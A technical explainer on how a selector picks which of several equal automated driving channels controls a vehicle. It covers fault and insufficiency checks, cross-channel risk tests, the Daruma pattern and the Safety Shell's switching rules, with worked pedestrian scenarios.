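# Selecting Among Redundant AI Driving Controllers When None Is the Primary

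## What a selector among equal driving channels is

An automated driving system is the combination of sensors, computers and software that drives a vehicle in place of a person. Some vehicles and vehicle designs have several such systems. Each complete system, from sensor data to a planned trajectory (the positions and speeds intended for the next few seconds), is called a channel and could drive the vehicle alone. Because the vehicle has only one set of steering, brakes and drive, a component called the selector decides which channel's trajectory controls them at each moment. Engineers often name one channel the primary, which drives unless it is found faulty. When there is no primary, the selector must choose among equal channels several times a second, usually without reliable information about the road to judge their trajectories by.

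### The driving task and the parts of a channel

The standards body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, a driver supervises the system. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4, the system works without human supervision within a defined set of conditions called its operational design domain. Automation transfers the dynamic driving task from person to machine. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes this task as locating the vehicle, understanding the road ahead and the obstacles on it, and planning and acting over short and intermediate time horizons.

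A channel plans the vehicle's motion in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) supply raw data. From these the channel builds a world model, its estimate of where the vehicle is, how the road runs, which objects are nearby and how they will move. A motion planner then turns the world model into a trajectory. In *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023), a channel ends there, and all channels share the low-level controllers and actuators that carry out the trajectory. Channels may also share sensors, although a vehicle that must survive the loss of a sensor needs at least some that belong to only one channel. Hanselaar and colleagues expect their selector to run about every 0.05 to 0.2 seconds, in step with the sensors.

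### Faults and functional insufficiencies

A channel can go wrong because something in it breaks. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) gives a flipped memory bit and a software deadlock as examples. The automotive standard ISO 26262 covers such faults, and engineers have effective tools against them, such as error-correcting codes and watchdogs that detect when a process stops responding.

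A channel can also go wrong when all its components work as designed. Fu and colleagues describe a recorded drive in which a car was turning right at a T-junction. Its software detected and correctly tracked a pedestrian but failed to predict that the pedestrian would cross the street. The car did not slow down, and the human driver took over. No component had failed, so there was no fault for a watchdog to detect. This kind of problem is called a functional insufficiency. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers functional insufficiencies, which cause more human takeovers in road tests than faults do.

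Törngren and colleagues explain why insufficiencies are a harder problem than faults. Engineers can find a fault and repair it, or build the system to tolerate it, and ISO 26262 assumes that faults occur independently of the traffic situation. A performance limit never disappears entirely, and it appears only in particular situations, which are likely to be the ones in which it is dangerous. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which presents the framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system, similarly argues that enough testing will always turn up violations of a requirement such as detecting every pedestrian within 50 metres to an accuracy of one metre.

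Werling and colleagues disagree, though, with designing against the two kinds of failure separately. Most software components in a Level 3 vehicle can fail in either way, so they want one safety concept to cover both. The boundary blurs in practice. When Fu and colleagues ran driving software on an overloaded graphics processor, the computer dropped video frames, so the software missed objects. The distinction matters for a selector mainly because a fault often leaves a trace, such as a missing message or an error flag, while an insufficiency may show up only as a bad trajectory.

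### Why one channel may not suffice

When a driver is watching, one channel and a simple safeguard can be enough. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping assistant. A limit on steering force prevents swerves too violent for any driver to correct, and the driver handles gentler departures from the lane, so one lapse in a thousand hours might be acceptable. Without an attentive driver, the system must handle those departures itself, and every component that detects or responds to a danger has to meet demanding safety requirements. For Level 4, Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, consider a single computing channel rarely acceptable, because the whole system fails if that channel does.

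Redundancy can also make it easier to demonstrate that a system is safe enough. Werling and colleagues work through a scenario, with illustrative numbers, in which a stopped car juts into the lane, and they arrive at a tolerable failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter. Demonstrating that for one undivided system would take about two million encounters without a failure. In a simpler example, a camera, a lidar and a radar watch for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of the three report one. Over 1,000 encounters, the individual sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. From those counts, Werling and colleagues calculate a failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the combination, which would take around 100,000 faultless stops to demonstrate without redundancy. The hundredfold reduction depends on the sensors missing pedestrians independently of one another, which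 they assume for a first analysis.

Copying a channel does not provide that independence. Koopman, Wagner and colleagues observe in their 2021 patent, *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, that the same software on two computers will probably fail on both at the same time, from the same defect. The channels therefore have to differ in their sensors, algorithms or code, but then they will also produce different plans, even when all of them are sound. Törngren and colleagues (2018) objected to duplicating the main driving function because, although it may keep the vehicle going, it does not make either copy easier to certify and leaves open what to do when two diverse channels disagree. A selector is one way to handle that disagreement, but it does not make certification easier.

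The vehicle also cannot avoid this choice by switching itself off. Törngren and colleagues note that stopping may be risky in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel, and Hanselaar and colleagues add railway crossings. A controlled stop, which engineers call a minimal risk manoeuvre, takes several seconds of perception and steering, so some part of the vehicle must still be able to carry it out. Designs of this kind usually also keep an escape trajectory, often hard braking, for when no channel offers a safe plan. It is a last resort because hard braking in traffic is itself dangerous.

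### Three other ways to use several channels

Suppose a car with three channels approaches a pedestrian who is standing near the kerb and about to step into the road. Channel A misses her and plans to continue at the same speed. Channel B detects her and plans to brake. Channel C also detects her but plans to steer around her. None of the channels has a fault, because every process is running and every message arrives on time.

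Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024), a preview of a talk on the findings of an industry and university working group, lists hot stand-by, doer/checker and voting among the patterns common to most architectures.

In a **primary with standby** arrangement, the primary drives while a second channel runs alongside it or waits to start. A health monitor decides which channel drives by checking for signs of breakdown, without evaluating their plans. *Functional System Architectures towards Fully Automated Driving* (Taş, Kuhnt and colleagues) describes a basic form of this in A1, the car that won a Korean competition for autonomous vehicles in 2012. One module watched the life signals of the others and backed up any critical module that failed, which prevented some accidents from software errors. Disagreement between plans has no effect because nothing compares them. If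 channel A is the primary, the car drives on towards the pedestrian because A's life signal is perfect.

**Doer/checker with fallback.** One channel, the doer, again drives by default, but a separate checker tests its trajectory for danger. In the version that Drago and colleagues model, the checker has its own model of the surroundings, and its veto transfers control to a fallback that only performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. BMW's Level 3 system, for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, is similar. A comfort channel drives using fused data from all sensors, and the car switches to a safe fallback trajectory when at least two single-sensor channels detect a safety limit violation. With channel A as the doer, the pedestrian's safety depends on whether the checker detects her. If it does, the car stops and its journey ends. A false alarm also stops the car, and Hanselaar and colleagues regard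 these needless stops as the main weakness of this type of design.

**Voting.** All channels compute the full task and none drives by default. The judge is a voter that measures how similar their outputs are. Drago and colleagues describe a voter that forwards an output when at least two channels roughly agree on it. If all three differ, the voter forwards nothing and the vehicle carries out a stored minimal risk manoeuvre. If only one channel still produces an output, the voter forwards it without a comparison. Other designs merge outputs instead of comparing them. Hanselaar and colleagues discuss one in which the planner may use only the space that two perception systems both report as free. In the pedestrian scene the three plans differ, so a car with a comparing voter stops, although B and C each had a workable plan. If a second channel had also missed the pedestrian, the two wrong plans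 would have matched and the voter would have forwarded one of them.

### What sets the selector apart

A selector among equals can let channel B or channel C continue the drive. This requires every channel to compute the full task all the time, so that its plan is ready when the selector chooses it. Hanselaar and colleagues write the choice at time step k as C(k), which takes exactly one value from the set {1, 2, …, n, T_escape}, where the numbers identify the n channels and T_escape is the escape trajectory. The selector cannot blend plans. This restriction is useful because a path halfway between A's straight line and C's detour would pass closer to the pedestrian than C's detour would, and no channel would have planned it. The choice can change at each step, so the channel that drives now may be replaced a tenth of a second later.

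The voter that Drago and colleagues describe also forwards one channel's output whole, so voters and selectors are less distinct than their names suggest. The difference is that a voter chooses a plan because it resembles another plan, whereas the selectors discussed here estimate how dangerous each plan is and may choose one that resembles no other.

Fu and colleagues motivate their selector design, Daruma, with an invented sequence of seven time steps. At step 4 all three channels are impaired, and the best the vehicle can do is find a channel whose insufficiency is not critical or take evasive action. At step 5 an insufficiency affects only channel 1, but by step 7 channel 1 is the only sound one. Any channel chosen as the permanent driver would therefore be impaired at some step when another was not. The practical difference from a primary and standby is that the selector switches between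 channels even when the system contains no faults, as Terechko, Fu and colleagues describe in their own account of Daruma.

Channels of equal standing need not be equally capable. Hanselaar and colleagues gave the third channel in their simulations a less capable planner with a top speed of 50 km/h, reasoning that cost would push manufacturers towards cheaper additional channels. It still qualifies as a channel because it could continue the journey.

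The field's terms don't always make these differences clear. Hanselaar and colleagues call the selector an arbiter, Fu and colleagues call it a high-level arbiter, and other writers use chooser or decider. Werling and colleagues also have an arbiter, but theirs steps in only when the comfort channel has not responded sufficiently, and the "channels" that trigger it are single-sensor chains that can only request emergency braking. The "priority selector" in the patent by Koopman and colleagues belongs with the primary designs despite its name, because it follows a fixed order. It uses the primary's output if that output passes its check, otherwise the output of a second channel built to bring the vehicle to safety, and otherwise a default.

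"No primary" is better understood as a matter of degree, because a design that selects among several channels can also come to favor one of them. The Safety Shell ranks its channels by preference, and its first rule is to use the most preferred one whenever safety and comfort allow. Hanselaar and colleagues say this leads to increasing use of that channel, so on a quiet road the car may behave for hours as if it had a primary. The design can lower a channel's rank when its recent plans have repeatedly looked unsafe, but the published simulations used a fixed ranking, with this correction switched off because the scenarios were too short for it to matter. Even with a fixed ranking, control could pass from the top channel, without any fault, to another that continued the journey, so this was not a traditional primary and standby arrangement.

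However the ranking works, the selector lacks ground truth, meaning a reliable record of what is on the road. In supervised tests, a human driver supplies an approximation of it. In an unsupervised vehicle, as Hanselaar and colleagues stress, no channel measures it directly, so a difference between two channels does not reveal which of them is wrong, or whether both are. If A's world model shows an empty kerb and the other two show a pedestrian, A may have missed a person, or B and C may both have mistaken a shadow for one, in which case braking sharply in front of a lorry is the dangerous plan. Extra cameras for the selector would not solve this problem, because whatever it computed from them would be another world model with its own insufficiencies. Apart from health signals, the selector can use only the channels' own world models and trajectories.

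## What the selector can observe about each channel

The selector can read health signals without interpreting a trajectory or a world model, so they are the easiest observations to collect but also the least informative. Checks on a trajectory reveal more. Checks between channels reveal even more, but they need more data from each channel, and their value depends on how good the other channels are.

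### Liveness

Liveness checks test whether a channel is sending messages on its fixed schedule. The channel emits a heartbeat, a short message containing a counter that rises by one each time. If the next heartbeat misses its deadline, a watchdog timer runs out and the selector treats the channel as dead. A frozen process can leave its last message in memory, and the counter keeps the selector from mistaking that message for a new one. Timestamps show how old the data are. At 50 km/h a car covers almost three metres in 0.2 seconds, so a plan based on stale data starts in the wrong place. A checksum is a number the sender calculates from a message's contents. The receiver recalculates it, and a mismatch means that something altered the message on the way.

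Together these checks catch crashed processes, broken connections, late messages and bits that flip in transit. They do not show whether the content was right when it was sent, since the checksum of a dangerous trajectory is correct if the trajectory arrives intact. Hanselaar and colleagues examined a published set of protective design patterns, including heartbeats, sanity checks and condition monitoring, and concluded that none could detect a missing object, an object in the wrong state or a misjudged stretch of drivable road.

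In the master's thesis *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation*, Selva Kumar (2024) describes two neural-network driving programs running side by side in a simulator. On one route the car crashed, and both programs went on producing planned paths after the collision, so a liveness check would have passed them both.

### Diagnostics and stated confidence

A channel can also report on its own condition. It may raise an error flag when a camera is dirty or its planner finds no solution, and a separate checker may report that the weather or road is outside the operational design domain. These reports depend on accurate perception. Fu and colleagues list wrong weather classification among 16 types of insufficiency and point out that it can leave a camera in use when the light is too poor for it.

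The same researchers watched 32 videos of road tests, a little over ten hours in total, of automated driving systems from nine brands. They compared the real street with the world model on the car's display and found 71 driving scenarios in which the system's output was deficient. In 62 of them, a collision or a dangerous situation could have followed if the driver had not stepped in or if other road users had behaved differently. The systems showed no sign of an internal fault in these scenarios. A display doesn't show everything a channel records internally, and some of the videos came from the companies themselves, so the study can't establish how often self-diagnosis works. It does show that a channel that gives no warning may still be about to do something dangerous.

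Confidence values give more detail than an error flag. A neural network that detects objects usually attaches a number between 0 and 1 to each detection. If the network is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the objects it reports with a confidence of 0.9 really exist. But a pedestrian the network misses gets no number. In the scene from the previous section, where channel A misses a pedestrian at the kerb and channels B and C detect her, A could report an empty kerb and no low-confidence detections, while B reports a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.6. A selector that picks the more confident channel would choose A. Confidence values from different networks also aren't directly comparable unless engineers have calibrated them against the same data.

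### Physical limits on a trajectory

The selector can recognise some trajectories as bad on any road by calculating the motion they require. It can calculate acceleration from a plan's successive speeds, and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) from its successive accelerations. In a bend, the sideways acceleration is v²κ, where v is the speed and κ is the curvature (one divided by the radius). Taking a bend with a radius of 20 metres at 50 km/h would require 9.6 m/s². Hanselaar and colleagues use 8 m/s² for the hardest braking in their calculations, so such a plan probably requires more grip than the tyres have.

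A plan's first point must also match the vehicle's current position, heading and speed, and most of the plan should repeat the one the channel sent a moment earlier. Selva Kumar compares each new path with up to ten previous ones from the same channel, using the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, and neither turns back, the Fréchet distance is the shortest leash that lets both finish. The score is 1/(1 + d), where d is this distance, and a score below 0.7 counts as a violation. If positions are in metres, the limit is a deviation of about 43 centimetres.

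These tests catch corrupted plans, manoeuvres the vehicle can't perform and planners that keep switching between two options, but they don't catch channel A. Suppose the car is doing 50 km/h and the pedestrian is about to step out 28 metres ahead. Channel A plans to go straight on at a constant speed for three seconds, which means the car hits her in two. The plan has zero acceleration, jerk and curvature, starts exactly where the car is, and repeats the one before. Channel A's heartbeats arrive on time and its checksums are correct, so it passes every liveness and limit test.

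Channel C does worse on the same tests. It has just replaced a straight path with one that ends two metres to the side, so its continuity score falls to about 0.33, which counts as a violation. The check therefore flags C, which responded to the pedestrian, and passes the channel that missed her. Because a sudden change of plan is ambiguous, a selector that rejected every discontinuous plan would also reject evasive manoeuvres. Selva Kumar suggests that a drop in continuity together with a rising collision risk might instead help to identify when something crosses in front of the car, since both programs changed their plans at such crossings in the simulations.

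### Similarity between channels

The selector can compare almost any part of the channels' outputs, including the vehicle's own position, the number of objects, their size and orientation, and the planned paths. Fu and colleagues reason that if several channels place an object at the same spot with a similar predicted motion, the object is more likely to be there, provided that the channels are reliable and different enough.

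Selva Kumar compares two planned paths by measuring the distance dₙ between their n-th points, turning it into a similarity of 1/(1 + dₙ), and taking a weighted average. Each point counts five per cent less than the one before because earlier points matter more for the immediate decision. An average below 0.6 is a violation.

In the pedestrian scene, this score does not show which plans avoid the pedestrian. If each plan has six points half a second apart, B brakes at 4 m/s², and C keeps its speed while moving steadily two metres sideways, then A and B score 0.25, B and C score 0.24, and A and C score 0.51. All three scores are below the threshold, so the selector detects disagreement between every pair. B and C both avoid the pedestrian but are the least similar pair, while the most similar pair is C and A, the plan that hits her.

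When an object appears in only one of the object lists, the selector has no matching object to compare it with for position or size, so in Selva Kumar's scheme it mainly affects the count. The thesis sets no threshold for differences in count, on the grounds that a missing or additional object is not necessarily dangerous. That is reasonable, because one of the two programs reported many ghost objects in low light, and an alarm for each would have been useless. But a missed pedestrian produces the same difference in count as a ghost object.

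Fu and colleagues reject similarity as the sole basis for a choice, and they argue from a scene much like this one. A child is crossing the street. The red and blue channels detect the child and the green channel doesn't. Red plans to stop, while green and blue both plan to drive straight on. A majority vote on the plans would send the car towards the child. A vote on the objects would give the opposite result, because two channels out of three report a child, so the outcome depends on which output the designer decides to compare. (The paper attributes the wrong majority to the detections, but by its own description the majority lies in the plans.)

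A similarity check can also raise an alarm when there is no danger. If one channel plans to pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, both may be safe. Hanselaar and colleagues similarly criticize designs that compare world models directly, because different perception systems constantly differ in ways that don't matter, and each difference can stop the car. A similarity check also can't detect an error that all channels share, as when both programs missed the same bicycle on one of Selva Kumar's routes.

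Fu and colleagues still use similarity as one of several inputs. They propose giving a match more credit when it recurs several times in a row, which would filter out chance agreement. They also suggest comparing the risks the channels predict over time, so that two different but equally safe plans would have similar risk profiles.

### One channel's plan in another's world model

A more direct test is to simulate one channel's trajectory in another channel's world model. The selector steps through the next few seconds, moving the vehicle along the trajectory and every object along its predicted path, and looks for collisions or departures from the road. Three channels produce three trajectories and three world models, so there are nine tests. In the pedestrian scene, if the way around her is free, the results are as follows.

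| Plan | In A's world model (empty kerb) | In B's world model (pedestrian) | In C's world model (pedestrian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: continue straight | clear | collision | collision |
| B: brake | clear | clear | clear |
| C: steer around her | clear | clear | clear |

The table's diagonal from top left to bottom right contains the tests that each channel could run on itself, and all three channels pass. A's mistake shows up only in the other columns. The table also distinguishes harmless disagreement from dangerous disagreement, because B and C propose very different manoeuvres and both pass every test.

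Fu and colleagues describe three ways to calculate an entry. The simplest is to check whether the shapes of the vehicle and the objects overlap at each moment. The second, used by the Safety Shell, is to estimate the probability of a collision over time, which can also be used to determine how long the selector may wait before acting. In one of the Safety Shell's simulated cases, channel 1 placed a pedestrian too far from the road, and channel 2's world model showed channel 1's plan becoming unacceptably risky 1.8 seconds ahead. The third is to train a neural network to recognise risk from the channels' combined outputs.

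The version of the software Selva Kumar used relies on two standard measures from traffic research. Time to collision is the time until two road users collide if both hold their course and speed. For channel A, it is two seconds. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there, so it also measures near misses.

The test can account for traffic rules if channels pass on the reasons for their plans. Fu and colleagues give the example of one channel that plans to stop and another that plans to accelerate. Without further information, the second plan looks better because it continues the journey. If the first channel gives a red light as its reason for stopping, the second plan can receive a low safety score. This situation came up in Selva Kumar's simulations, where one program kept planning a path while the car stood at a red light.

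The test still cannot establish which world model is right, and prediction errors can make its result wrong. For example, if every world model contains the pedestrian but wrongly predicts that she will stay on the kerb, A's plan passes in all of them.

To place A's plan in B's world model, the selector also needs to know where the car is in both, and the channels may disagree about that. A one-metre position error can make a pedestrian on the kerb appear to be in the car's path, or the reverse. Selva Kumar treats inconsistent positions as a hazard in their own right and looks for them with two signals: the distance between the channels' position estimates, and the variance of the resulting score over five successive readings. The variance helps distinguish estimates that jump about from ones that differ by a steady amount.

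### Recent record

A selector can also track how a channel has performed over time. The Safety Shell counts how often, within a rolling time window, a channel's plans have left too little time for a comfortable response. If that count is g, the design divides the channel's standing by 1 + ρg, where engineers set ρ by experiment. With ρ at 0.1, five such events would cut the channel's standing by a third.

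A count of how often each channel's plans have looked unsafe helps with problems that persist, such as a camera facing a low sun for several minutes. It does little when a channel misses a single pedestrian, because that miss may be the first sign of trouble. One channel's false detections can also distort the counts of others. In the Safety Shell, a plan looks unsafe as soon as any one world model shows too much risk, so a channel that keeps detecting objects that aren't there can damage the record of channels whose plans pass through those locations.

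Selva Kumar's measure depends less on the other channels. At each step, the monitor calculates what share of the objects a channel detected one step earlier have moved as the channel predicted. A share below one half is a violation. An object that appears without having been predicted counts as a miss, so finally detecting the pedestrian would lower A's score, but by then the car might be too close. Until then, the calculation would leave her out, because it takes the "actual" positions from A's own detections.

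Terechko and colleagues note that a monitor can record that two channels repeatedly classify the same kind of object differently without determining which is right. If many vehicles upload the same disagreement, the manufacturer can later investigate, retrain the network at fault and send the correction to the fleet.

### The Daruma pattern

Fu and colleagues at NXP and Eindhoven University of Technology combine these observations in the Daruma pattern. Each channel shares its world model, its predictions of how objects will move, its planned trajectory and its assessment of the traffic rules. Automated vehicles already show passengers much of this information on a screen, so the pattern treats channels largely as black boxes and doesn't require changes to their algorithms.

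A cross-channel analysis component then measures how similar the channels' outputs are, calculates the risk of each plan in each world model, and adds preferences. The preferences are weights rather than observations of the present situation. Engineers set them in advance or the system adjusts them while driving, for instance to favour the most advanced channel on the type of road it was designed for.

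Ordinary fault monitors and the check on the operational design domain run separately. A component called safety fusion merges their findings with those of the cross-channel analysis into one safety score per channel. The last component, the high-level arbiter, is the actual selector. It uses the scores to choose a safe channel and also weighs comfort, efficiency and similar considerations. In the simplest version, each score is zero or one. In the pedestrian scene, A would get a zero for its two predicted collisions and B and C would each get a one, so the arbiter would choose between braking and steering.

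Fu and colleagues leave the method of fusion open, but mention a decision tree or a weighted sum as possibilities. The choice could be important because in a weighted sum, Channel A's perfect marks for liveness, smoothness and continuity could partly make up for a predicted collision. A decision tree that tests for collisions first would not allow that. Fu and colleagues leave both the cross-channel algorithms and the fusion to future research. Their simulation ran three driving programs one after another through the same traffic to test whether their errors differ, but did not test whether Daruma chooses well.

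Fu and colleagues say that designers can add channels to increase safety without compromising availability. Each added channel gives the arbiter another plan to choose from, but it also adds a world model that can contain ghosts (false obstacles). If each of three world models independently shows a ghost in front of a given plan one per cent of the time, at least one of them will do so almost three per cent of the time. Hanselaar and colleagues acknowledge that in their own design, cross-checking could mark many of the plans as too risky at a crowded junction. Fu and colleagues also warn that a channel that is poor in many situations can make the whole system worse.

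Selva Kumar's thesis offers some evidence on how well such observations work. It used NXP's Daruma software with the two neural-network programs on routes through six simulated towns. The monitor looked for three hazards: driving too close to the vehicle in front, having another vehicle too close behind, and inconsistent position estimates. It found 104 of the 119 cases identified by manual review and raised 16 false alarms. Tailgating by the car itself was the hardest hazard to recognise. The monitor found 18 of 25 such cases and raised ten false alarms.

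These figures are probably too favorable. Selva Kumar tuned the thresholds by hand for this test setup, and the review counted only hazards that appeared in the combined world model of the two programs, so it would have left out any danger that both missed. The evidence that the calculations are fast enough is stronger. Monitoring two channels on an automotive processor took about 15 milliseconds on average, with rare peaks slightly above the 25-millisecond limit. At the rates that Hanselaar and colleagues expect, a selector has at least 50 milliseconds per cycle.

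### Channels without a readable world model

Any check beyond the limit tests is harder when a channel is an end-to-end neural network, a single trained model that turns sensor data into a trajectory. Such a network may represent a pedestrian internally, but it may not output a list of objects that another component can read.

Without object lists, the selector can still check liveness, physical limits and continuity, because these checks need only messages and a path. It can also compare planned paths. It cannot use six of the 13 measures in Selva Kumar's summary: the count, position, orientation, size and predicted path of objects, and the accuracy of earlier predictions.

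In the cross-channel test, other channels' world models can still test an opaque channel's plan, but its world model cannot be used to test their plans. If m of n channels are opaque, n × (n − m) tests remain. With three channels, that means nine tests if all are readable, six if one is opaque, three if two are, and none if all are.

In the pedestrian scene, how much the selector loses depends heavily on which channel is opaque. If only A is opaque, the selector loses little, because A's plan still fails in the world models of B and C. If B and C are both opaque, the only readable world model is A's, which shows an empty kerb, so all three plans pass. B's braking is then the only clue that something is wrong, and it is a weak one, because a network might brake the same way for a pedestrian, a false detection or a red light.

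Designers can restore some of the missing information by training the network to output objects alongside its trajectory. Both programs in Selva Kumar's tests were neural networks, and both supplied object lists to Daruma. Because the list and the trajectory come from different output stages, a pedestrian on the list may have had no influence on the plan. The selector can detect one form of this problem by testing a channel's plan in that channel's own world model. If the plan runs through an object on the channel's list, at least one of the two is wrong.

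Another option is a separate perception system with no planner of its own. The selector can check each channel's plan against what this system detects. This check may expose a dangerous plan but can't provide a better one, and if the system detects objects that aren't there, it can rule out sound plans.

Engineers can also estimate an opaque network's uncertainty from the outside by running several separately trained copies on the same input and measuring how much their trajectories differ. This method needs no world model, and large differences suggest that the situation is unfamiliar. But copies trained on similar data may all miss the same pedestrian. Their trajectories would then be similar, and the estimated uncertainty would be low despite the error.

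## How the observations become a choice of channel

Several times a second, the system must use the observations to decide which channel drives and whether to switch now or wait for the next update. Daruma does not specify how to make this decision. The most fully published rule for it is the Safety Shell of Hanselaar and colleagues. It uses the cross-channel tests to calculate, for each channel, the time left before only an emergency manoeuvre can keep the vehicle safe, and compares that time with a few preset values.

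### From a risk to a deadline

The Safety Shell tests every trajectory in every world model, as in the three-by-three table for the pedestrian scene. Instead of "clear" or "collision", each cell holds a curve of risk over the next few seconds. For trajectory j in world model i, the risk at a future moment τ is

R_ij(τ) = Σ_E P_E,ij(τ) × S_E,ij(τ)

The sum runs over adverse events E, such as colliding or leaving the lane. P is the probability that the event happens in the short interval beginning at τ, and S is its severity.

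Hanselaar and colleagues calculate the probabilities from time to collision, post-encroachment time and distance, using S-shaped curves that they adjusted by hand until the results looked reasonable. Severity rises with impact speed, from 1 to 2 for collisions with people and vehicles, so that even a slow collision counts. The researchers call a risk of 0.25 or more "unreasonable", a threshold they describe as the experimenter's subjective feeling. A plan therefore fails at a collision probability of between 12.5 and 25 per cent, depending on impact speed. The probabilities do not come from crash statistics, so they are useful for comparing plans but would be poor estimates of how often cars crash.

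From these curves the selector calculates two times for each trajectory:

- The **first moment of unreasonable risk**, U_j, is the earliest τ at which R_ij(τ) reaches the threshold in at least one world model. If that never happens within the prediction horizon, U_j is infinite.
- The **last safe intervention time**, L_j, is the longest the vehicle can follow trajectory j and still escape. The selector splices the escape trajectory onto trajectory j at successive moments before U_j and recalculates the risk. L_j is the latest splice that keeps the risk below the threshold in all world models. It is zero if no splice works and infinite if the plan was never risky.

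In the published version, the escape trajectory is full braking along the path channel j planned. For example, a car might be travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a plan that leads into a stationary obstacle 55 metres ahead. Braking at 8 m/s² stops the car in 25 metres. If a collision is the only risk that counts, the car can drive another 30 metres before it must brake, so L_j is 1.5 seconds.

That deadline depends on the assumed braking. On a slippery road that allows 4 m/s², the same car needs 50 metres to stop, which leaves a quarter of a second before the deadline. Hanselaar and colleagues define the escape trajectory by the vehicle's maximum allowable capacity, so a selector in a real car would need a reliable estimate of the available grip. Overestimating the grip would set every deadline too late, whichever channel was driving.

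### Preference measured in seconds

Each channel also has a consideration time, c_i. Channel i can replace the driving channel j on safety grounds only once L_j has fallen to c_i or below. A long consideration time expresses a high preference for a channel because it lets that channel take over early. Hanselaar and colleagues concede that comparing a preference with a danger may look strange, but both are in seconds.

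They derive a starting value from braking comfort. Suppose the car approaches a stationary object at speed v. Emergency braking at a_L needs a distance of v²/2a_L, and gentler braking at a_i needs v²/2a_i. Dividing the difference by the speed shows how long before the emergency deadline the gentler braking has to begin:

c_i = (1/v) × (v²/2a_i − v²/2a_L)

At 20 m/s, emergency braking at 8 m/s² takes 25 metres. Braking at 3.5 m/s² takes 57.1 metres, and the car covers the extra 32.1 metres in about 1.6 seconds. Braking at 4.5 m/s² takes 44.4 metres, and the car covers the extra 19.4 metres in about 1.0 second. A less preferred channel therefore takes over later and has to brake harder.

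Hanselaar and colleagues set the consideration times of channels 1, 2 and 3 at 1.8, 1.5 and 1.0 seconds in their simulations. They use these values at every speed, although the formula's result is proportional to speed. By the same arithmetic, 1.5 seconds corresponds to braking at about 2.4 m/s² from 10 m/s but 4.1 m/s² from 25 m/s, so a handover that passengers barely notice in town could brake the car quite firmly on a fast road.

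There is no formal rule for tuning the times. The advice is to give a short time to a channel that is uncomfortable or prone to false alarms, so that it can correct itself before it can take control. Fu and colleagues argue that such waiting greatly improves availability because intermittent errors disappear before the selector acts on them. During the wait, however, the car keeps following a plan that has failed a test. At 20 m/s, it covers eight metres while L_j falls from 1.9 to 1.5 seconds.

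### The three rules in order

In the simulations, a plan counted as sufficiently safe if its last safe intervention time was at least 1.9 seconds and immediately dangerous if it was 0.4 seconds or less. Every 0.1 seconds, the selector starts from the current channel j and applies three rules in order until one gives a result.

1. The preference rule applies if at least 20 steps, or two seconds, have passed since the last switch. If a channel with a longer consideration time than channel j has a sufficiently safe plan, the most preferred such channel takes over.
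2. The danger rule looks for channels that have a sufficiently safe plan and a consideration time of at least L_j. The most preferred of them takes over, however recent the last switch.
3. The emergency rule covers what remains. Channel j continues if L_j is above 0.4 seconds. Otherwise the escape trajectory begins, along the path of whichever channel has the largest last safe intervention time.

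The danger rule picks the most preferred of the safe plans, even if another is safer. Hanselaar and colleagues chose this because a rule that always maximised safety would stop the car more often.

Under these rules, the fixed threshold for "sufficiently safe" can make the car brake hard while another channel still has a usable plan. Suppose channel 1 is driving with 0.4 seconds left and channel 2 has 1.8 seconds. Channel 2 misses the threshold by a tenth of a second, so the car cannot switch to it under the danger rule. The car brakes hard along channel 2's path, although it could have followed channel 2's plan for more than a second while looking for a better option. Hanselaar and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. When every option is immediately dangerous, their rule selects the escape trajectory even if some channel's plan would expose people to less risk.

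The equations also contain a small inconsistency. The check for whether a suitable channel exists accepts a plan at exactly 1.9 seconds, but the formula that picks the channel requires more than 1.9. Times in the simulations come in tenths of a second, so this case can occur. The inconsistency is easy to correct, but it suggests why verifying such a selector is a separate task.

### Two pedestrians

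Hanselaar and colleagues apply the rules to the two-channel case mentioned earlier, in which channel 1 is driving and places a pedestrian too far from the road. In channel 2's world model, channel 1's plan becomes unreasonably risky in 1.8 seconds, and the last safe moment to intervene is in 1.6 seconds.

| | Step k | Step k + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Last safe intervention time of channel 1 | 1.6 s | 1.5 s |
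| Consideration time of channel 2 | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Result | channel 1 continues | channel 2 takes over |

At step k, the preference rule gives no reason to switch because channel 1 is already the most preferred. The danger rule excludes channel 2 because 1.5 seconds is less than 1.6. The emergency rule leaves channel 1 in control because 1.6 seconds is well above the limit. One step later, channel 1 still misplaces the pedestrian, the deadline is a tenth of a second closer, and the danger rule switches control to channel 2, which continues the journey.

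If channel 1 had corrected its plan in that tenth of a second, the system would not have switched channels. If channel 2 had detected the pedestrian only when the deadline was 0.9 seconds away, there would have been no time to wait for a correction, and channel 2 would have taken over at once, provided its own plan was safe enough.

The same rules apply to the earlier scene, in which channel A plans to drive straight on at 50 km/h, B to brake and C to steer around a pedestrian 28 metres ahead. Full braking takes about 12 metres, so if hitting her is the only risk counted, A's deadline is about 1.1 seconds away. With consideration times of 1.8, 1.5 and 1.0 seconds for A, B and C, the danger rule allows B but not yet C, so the car brakes. If the times of B and C were swapped, the car would steer around her. Both plans passed the cross-channel tests in all three world models, so the choice between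 them depends on an engineer's earlier judgement of the two channels.

### One world model is enough to fail a plan

Because both times depend on every world model, a plan can fail on the basis of any single one, even if all the others show it to be safe. If four channels report a clear road and one reports a pedestrian, every plan that would hit that pedestrian fails. This is a sensible response to missed objects, which are often more dangerous than false detections, but it has drawbacks when the one world model that differs is wrong. Most of these drawbacks are deduced from the formulas, and the published tests only partly cover them.

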